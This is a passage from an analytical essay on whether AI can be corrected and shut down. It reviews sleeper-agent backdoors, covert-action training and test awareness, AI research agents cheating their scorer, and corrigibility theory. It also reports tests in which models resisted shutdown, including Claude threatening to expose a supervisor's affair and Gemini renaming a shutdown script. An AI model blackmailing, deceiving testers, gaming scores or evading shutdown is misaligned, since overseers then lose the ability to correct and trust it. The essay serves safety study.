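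Belrose and Pope's argument about secret plans is therefore strongest against plans that lower the score during training. A plan that does nothing until later has no drawback during training except that it takes up part of the network. A plan could even raise the score, if the model does well in training because it has worked out that this will help it later. *Appendices*, the supplement to an essay on how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover, defends this possibility. It argues that if pretending gets the best score, anyone who expects a powerful model not to pretend is claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent consistently falls short of the best score. Its author would feel reassured only after researchers had correctly predicted such shortfalls many times.

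Belrose and Pope could fairly object to treating the two parameters as separate. Real networks use many of the same parameters in different situations, so honesty learned in recognised exercises may spread to the rest. Researchers can partly measure how far it spreads.

Developers can't tell whether retraining has worked just by asking the model. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it sometimes kept up a deception when the testers asked follow-up questions.

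Jailbreaks are a more familiar sign that training can leave an old behaviour in place. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to do something its developers trained it not to do, and MIRI writes that a few words are enough to jailbreak every AI so far. Belrose and Pope don't count this as evidence that AI is hard to control, because in a jailbreak a person is still controlling the model. Marks replies that the developers wanted the model to refuse no matter what anyone typed, so they failed. On correction, I think Marks is right, because even if the jailbroken model isn't rebelling, the jailbreak shows that retraining made the behaviour harder to elicit without removing it.

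### What experiments have found

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which describes models they had trained to behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that this planted behaviour could survive standard safety training, including training on people's ratings. In some cases, training against examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour made the models better at recognising their trigger, so they looked safer than they were.

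The experiment shows that a model can go through normal corrective training and keep a serious fault that the training was supposed to remove. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a fault, because the researchers planted this one themselves. The models are also old by AI standards.

OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a more encouraging result in September 2025. They studied covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI trained two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of written principles before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require a model to refuse a task and alert someone if it can't follow them. Different researchers then separately built 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated situations, using different methods so that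 the models couldn't pass by repeating what they had practised.

The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Some rare but serious failures remained. In an internal OpenAI test that uses conversations similar to those of real users, deception fell less, from 31.4 percent to 14.2 percent. The tests use different methods, so the reductions aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI doesn't fully know why the second reduction was smaller.

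One possible reason is that the training also made the models more likely to recognize a test. To check whether this affected their behavior, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. The models acted covertly more often when remarks about being tested were removed, and less often when such remarks were added. The measured rates of covert action therefore depend partly on whether the model thinks it is being tested.

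Awareness of tests could greatly exaggerate the improvement, but o3 would have to recognise almost every test for awareness to explain all of it. Suppose o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and recognised one test in five before the training. Its overall rate of 13 percent would then mean that it acted covertly in about 16 percent of the others. If the training changed only its awareness, o3 would have had to recognise more than 97 percent of the tests afterwards for the overall rate to fall to 0.4 percent. If it recognised 60 percent afterwards, its rate in the others would have been 1 percent, and the real improvement would be about sixteenfold instead of thirtyfold. Nobody has measured these shares, but the example suggests that even a large rise in awareness could leave a substantial real improvement.

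The researchers could investigate this only because the models wrote out their reasoning in language people can read. OpenAI warns that the reasoning stays informative only if developers don't train on it directly, since a model could learn to write whatever gets a good score. OpenAI also thinks the field is unprepared for models that both recognise tests and reason in a form people can't follow.

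Christiano is less encouraged by the evidence on retraining. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he calls the available fixes "promising but partial", and according to the introduction, nobody can yet count on any of them. The *Sleeper Agents* result is the closest experimental support for his warning that penalised models may cheat more cleverly, though it concerned a planted trigger rather than cheating. MIRI's memo cites someone who was using Claude to write software. He reported that the model apologised when he caught it cheating, then went back to cheating in places that were harder to spot. This one user's account shows how an apology can mislead, but it isn't evidence about retraining, because complaining to a model doesn't change its parameters.

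### Letting AI do the retraining

The most extensive recent evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 act as researchers and try to correct ten faults in small, publicly available models. The faults included sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, revealing private information and obeying disguised harmful requests.

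Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the fault, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. The agents weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the program disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

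The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. A model that corrected 60 percent of users' false beliefs before training and 70 percent afterwards scored a quarter, because it gained 10 of a possible 40 percentage points. To combine several tests, the program multiplied their scores and took a root, so if a method brought no improvement on one test, its overall score was zero.

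The agents improved the models on all ten faults, including on an extra test for each fault that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models were safer than the originals in almost every comparison. But retraining reduced the faults without eliminating them. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap, so a model that failed 40 percent of the time would still fail about 30 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that when the agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

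For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The result is still good evidence that AI can speed up corrective training when the fault is easy to measure, especially since an agent costs about $4 an hour.

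A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might tamper with the scoring, and the developers would then have to correct that agent as well as the system they set out to fix.

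In another experiment, the AI researcher was slightly less capable than the model it was correcting. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a method that used only about 2,400 training examples and gave the model an alignment score of 65 percent. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's training, scored 72 percent.

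This is closer to the situation Belrose and Pope describe, in which a controllable AI helps people control a more capable one. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice tests, which addresses part of the problem OpenAI ran into. But Sonnet 5 chose its methods using the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final score, so the 65 percent figure isn't an independent check. It also covers only the ten faults.

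### When the system is more capable than its testers

Some of the advantages of retraining don't depend on how capable the model is. Developers who held a superintelligence's parameters could calculate their slopes with the same mathematics they use for a small model, and could still restore an earlier version. Chen and colleagues' agents also didn't need a stronger model for the target to imitate. In about three-quarters of their methods, the training examples drew on the target model's own outputs. This is encouraging because the most capable model in the world would have no stronger model to imitate. But in most of the experiments, the agents designing the methods were far more capable than the small models they corrected.

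Scoring is harder to carry over. A tester can check whether a model has revealed someone's address, however clever the model is, but may not be able to tell whether its plan for a national power grid contains a deliberate weakness. In 2023, OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that existing alignment techniques relied on people's ability to supervise AI and wouldn't scale to systems much smarter than people. MIRI still quotes them in its memo. AI testers have since taken over much of the scoring, but someone still has to determine whether their scores are correct.

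In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues examine what could go wrong if AI agents did alignment research for people. The agents might sabotage the work, or people and agents might try honestly and fail to find a solution, in which case the developers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third danger, that the research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents noticed. The developers would then release a misaligned system believing it was safe. Catching every dishonest agent wouldn't prevent this, because it could happen even if none of the agents had a hidden aim.

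Testing is also likely to become less informative as models improve. OpenAI found that ordinary capability training, unrelated to deception, made its models more aware of being tested. If developers run 300 realistic tests and see no failures, they can normally be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. That calculation assumes the model treats tests and real use alike. If a model can tell them apart, clean results are evidence of how it behaves in tests, and running 30,000 tests instead of 300 would reveal little more about how it behaves in real use.

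Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Byrnes's post, says that controlling the next generation of AI could mean two things. If each generation can make sure that the next one really shares its aims, he thinks Belrose and Pope's chain of generations works. But people might only be able to monitor the next generation closely enough to get useful work from it safely. That kind of control could fail once AIs do tasks that people find extremely hard to oversee, and any hidden aims would then begin to matter.

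Greenblatt is still fairly hopeful that AIs of roughly human ability could speed up safety research. He considers that avoiding a catastrophe might take as much work as the 300 best safety researchers would do in 500 years. To finish that in two years, AIs would have to do the work of 75,000 such researchers. He is somewhat optimistic that AIs could do enough if people delayed further development by one to three years at the critical point. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, doubts that faster research would be enough by itself, because other AIs would also be speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

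Developers could avoid some of these problems by correcting a model early, while it is still weak enough to test properly. But an early correction has to last through the rest of training, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. If the improvements fade, developers would have to correct the model again when it is more capable and the result is harder to check.

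## Systems built to accept correction

People could correct a system much more capable than themselves if it reported its own faults, left its off switch alone and never tried to fool its testers. This disposition is called corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four marks of a corrigible system:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
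- it doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
- it repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the damage;
- it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

Corrigibility does not fit neatly into the distinction between engineered and intrinsic control. Developers would have to train a system to be corrigible, so it counts as an engineered constraint. But once trained, the disposition would be part of the system. Anyone who stole a copy of the model would get the disposition too, unlike an off switch installed in the laboratory, though they might then train it away. Nuclear engineers would probably call such a feature inherent, since they use that word for safety that comes from choosing the right material.

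Corrigibility also separates the two halves of premise 3. A corrigible superintelligence might be able to block every new constraint and still let people impose them. People could then correct it after creation, but only because developers had made it corrigible before it could resist. Developers can retrain an unwilling system until it becomes able to resist, which may be long after it first runs, but from then on they need its cooperation.

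### Too little reason to stop, or too much

Soares and colleagues study a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning it scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest average score. Its designers want to combine its normal goal with a rule about the button in a way that meets five requirements. The agent must stop when somebody presses the button. It must have no incentive to prevent the press, and none to cause it. Any new agents it builds must obey the button too. If nobody presses the button, it must pursue its normal goal.

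The obvious design gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down when somebody presses its shutdown button. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100 to it, and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can hide the button, which lowers the chance to 10 percent, or behave alarmingly, which raises it to 90 percent. Either action reduces the value of its work by 5. Its average scores are as follows.

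| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent that values shutdown too little hides the shutdown button, and one that values it too much tries to get people to press it. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if the payoff for shutdown is between 88.75 and 101.25. If manipulating people lowers its utility by 1 instead of 5, the range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25. A more capable agent would presumably lose less by manipulating people, so its designers would have a narrower range to hit. The range also shifts if the agent finds a way to make its work worth more. If the work becomes worth 120, a shutdown payoff of 100 is too low, and the agent has a reason to hide the button.

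Stuart Armstrong proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's payoff so that, whatever it does, it expects to receive as much after the shutdown button is pressed as it would have if nobody had pressed it. This removes the agent's incentive to hide the button, but in the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever goes wrong after a press.

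The same design can make an agent cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10, and the adjustment would give it the same 10 after a press. It therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever its work went badly, so that people would press the button for it.

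Designers could also add a penalty for deceiving people. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have an incentive to mislead its programmers, so it would look for ways that fell outside their definition of deception. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They want an agent that never has that incentive, and they report that no design they know of meets all five requirements.

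These results show that a sensible-looking rule can give a capable agent an incentive its designers didn't intend. They don't establish that a trained language model must resist shutdown, because language models have no explicit utility function of this kind.

### Deferring because of doubt

A person who isn't sure what her employer wants has a reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a robot that wants whatever a particular human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because she will stop the action if it would be bad for her and allow it otherwise.

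The robot has to allow for human mistakes, though. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it is good. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Now suppose the human wrongly blocks a good action with probability e and wrongly allows a bad one with the same probability. Deferring to her is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e on average.

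| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Robot defers if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | about 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | about 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | about 0.02 |

A robot that is 60% confident its action is good will defer to a human who is wrong two times in five, but a robot that is 99% confident will bypass a human who is wrong one time in twenty, because it has less to learn from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot which is certain of the action's value should defer only to a perfectly rational human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

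A fixed error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for the robot to defer in those situations. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. But a robot that defers because it is uncertain still defers less as it becomes more confident.

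Ignoring human correction can do harm when a robot's confidence is misplaced, although a robot that is rightly confident serves people better by ignoring their mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks the probability is 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.6, and the human errs 5 percent of the time. The robot acts, for an average result of −2, when deferring would have averaged 5.3. People most need to correct a system when its judgement is faulty, which is also when it may misjudge how much correction it needs.

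Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn in other ways might disable its off switch, gather the information it needed, and then decide for itself.

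Soares and colleagues had already raised a different objection, that a robot can be uncertain about how to reach its goal without doubting the goal itself. They imagine an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and experiment to find out, while resisting every attempt to stop it from drugging them. The programmers would need it to doubt whether they had given it the right goal.

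The philosopher Thorstad is more optimistic. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so many agents that would otherwise prefer to stay on would prefer to shut down when asked.

How well this works depends on how harmful the agent thinks a bad action would be. Suppose the robot is 99 percent confident that its action is good, and a human who errs 5 percent of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is bad rises from 1 percent to about 16 percent. If a bad action has a value of −20, carrying on is still worth about 5, so the robot ignores her. If a bad action has a value of −200, the robot would have gone ahead before she spoke, but carrying on is now worth about −24, so it stops. This supports Thorstad's view for real catastrophes, provided the system cares about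 human catastrophes roughly as people do. He thinks anyone who expects otherwise needs to argue for it, because failing to do everything people want is very different from causing an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley, another philosopher, looks for a design that would work even if the system didn't care about people. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, ending when somebody shuts it down. The agent can prefer one ten-day life to another, but it has no preference between a ten-day life and a one-day life, however good or bad either is.

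A hypothetical agent whose only goal is to make paperclips makes 100 a day and will run for either one day or ten, with equal probability. Disabling its off switch would take the time needed to make 4 paperclips but raise the chance of a ten-day run to 90 percent. An ordinary maximiser would disable the switch, because doing so raises its average output from 550 paperclips to 906. Thornley's agent compares runs of equal length. It would leave the switch alone, because disabling it would reduce output from 100 to 96 in a one-day run and from 1,000 to 996 in a ten-day run.

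This avoids the narrow target that Soares and colleagues found. An ordinary maximiser has no preference between a short life and a long one only if it values them exactly equally, so one extra paperclip in the long life would make it prefer that life. Thornley's agent would remain undecided between lives of different lengths no matter how either was improved. He gives the example of someone who can't decide between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still can't decide when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although she definitely prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

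Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random, which makes the condition easier to train. Developers put the agent through the same situation many times and reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same length. They also prevent it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths and does best by choosing at random. Thornley thinks this is a simpler lesson than "never resist shutdown", which depends on human judgements about what counts as resisting. For example, the agent would have to learn that it may keep users happy so that they leave it on, but may not manipulate them into doing so.

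An agent with gaps in its preferences may be open to exploitation through a "money pump", a series of trades that each look acceptable but end with the agent having paid for something it could have had for free. A capable agent might notice this danger and fill in the gaps, which would bring back its reason to resist correction. Thornley replies that the agent could instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think this is irrational, but he says engineers need only care whether an agent can do it.

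In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested the training method on two language models. The test let the models give something up to influence when shutdown occurred, a choice unlike anything in their training. After the training, Qwen's average probability of doing so was 0.30, down from 0.62, and Llama's was 0.23, down from 0.42. Those are large improvements, but a model that fully met Thornley's conditions would never do this.

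Cullen and colleagues also report that simple game-playing agents trained this way scored 11 and 18 percent higher for "usefulness" in unfamiliar settings than conventionally trained agents. Thorstad points out that this measure compares an agent only with the best possible performance in a run of the same length. In his example, an agent has two moves to collect coins, or five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. A conventional agent presses the button to collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra moves are worth a thousand coins.

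Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for solving a problem that may be easier than people think. The sacrifice would be smaller if people, rather than the agent, decided how long it runs, since they could leave it on whenever its work was worth continuing. It would be larger for agents that have to look after themselves for long periods without instructions.

### Making shutdown or correction the only aim

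Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, which is one of the outcomes that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid. One benefit is that this goal would act as a tripwire. If such an AI became able to get around its restrictions, it would probably use that ability to switch itself off, and the shutdown would alert its developers. Goldstein and Robinson argue that they can overcome the objection that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) raises the more practical difficulty that an agent which seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it will switch itself off instead of working.

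Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes making corrigibility as a whole an AI's only aim. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. Any other goal could give it a reason to resist. An AI that also wanted to cure cancer, for example, would face a conflict if its developers decided to retrain it halfway through a promising trial. In an earlier series of essays, *0. CAST*, Harms argues that training corrigibility as one desirable property among many is therefore probably a bad idea.

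Harms hopes that people could recover if they narrowly failed to make an AI fully corrigible. An AI with slightly wrong values might defend them, but a mostly corrigible one might help people find and fix the remaining fault. It might not, because a small flaw in corrigibility could itself make the system hide that flaw. Harms has also found a serious mistake in his own mathematics. An agent that maximised his proposed formula for corrigibility would have had an incentive to ruin the world. He has withdrawn the formula but still favours corrigibility as the aim.

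An AI that cares only about its overseers' control would serve bad overseers too, because it would have no other values that might make it refuse. This is the danger at one end of Yampolskiy's range of control, where the machine does whatever people order. Making the AI more reluctant to follow bad orders would reduce this danger but give it a reason to resist some corrections.

Thornley's proposal has some experimental support, but it covers only shutdown. Harms's proposal covers all four marks of corrigibility. According to the summary of Wiblin's October 2025 interview with him, however, essentially no one had tested it, and there were no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers.

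### Whether current models accept shutdown

Tests of ordinary models give mixed results. Thorstad describes a test that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails. The emails revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In another test, the research group Palisade Research gave models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable of the thirteen models usually found a way to carry on. Clearer instructions almost stopped this in two of them but had much less effect on xAI's Grok 4.

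Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why models behave this way. The company's researchers built a similar test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each of several sets of instructions. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

| Instructions or situation | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
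| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else, and the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

The 7 percent figure overstates the resistance because it includes cases where the model only looked at a file or tried to submit its answers early. But in the second version, some of the failures were attempts to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run, even though the researchers had told the model to comply.

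Google DeepMind concludes that the model was confused about which instruction took priority and was trying to finish its task, so the test provides little evidence of a survival drive. The same clear instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they found Palisade's clarified instructions less effective in their own test. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 in a million shutdowns.

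A commenter on the study thinks "ambiguity" is the wrong explanation. He thinks the model works out that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. He expects this reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and he doubts that they can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. Someone replies that the results require only a model that avoids shutdown to finish a particular task, not one that generally seeks to preserve itself. The commenter answers that he worries about the same reasoning being applied to more tasks.

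The two sides mostly agree about what the models did but disagree about why. If the models were confused, clearer instructions should keep working, but if obedience merely outweighs a competing incentive, it could fail when that incentive grows. The control with no conflict can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict that a model will stop once it has finished its task. A better test would keep the instructions equally clear while steadily increasing the model's incentive to complete an unfinished task.

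Thorstad adds that nothing bad would have happened in the Palisade test if the models had kept running. A model that ignores a shutdown message to finish some sums might still stop if somebody told it that people would otherwise die. This limits the evidence that models resist shutdown, but it equally limits the evidence that they comply, because the Google DeepMind test also involved only sums.

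Developers can't test every situation a superintelligence might face, so they have to train it to be willing to stop and rely on that willingness carrying over to new situations. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that suggests the willingness might not carry over. They assume that training determines a system's values only in situations it has encountered, and that every set of values consistent with the training is equally likely. If a new situation offers shutdown and nine other states in which the system could remain indefinitely, a sufficiently patient system has at most about a one-in-ten chance of choosing shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because models learn general concepts. He writes that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

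He is probably right about most new situations, including the replacement threat that Gemini accepted. It is harder to say whether he is right about a system that could permanently stop people from switching it off. Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 percent of the runs where it failed to comply without a warning, and in 89 percent of those where it failed despite one. Its behaviour in those runs may reflect how it solves puzzles more than how it would respond to a real shutdown. All three models in the Google DeepMind study are from 2025, and none had a realistic way to prevent its developer from shutting it down.
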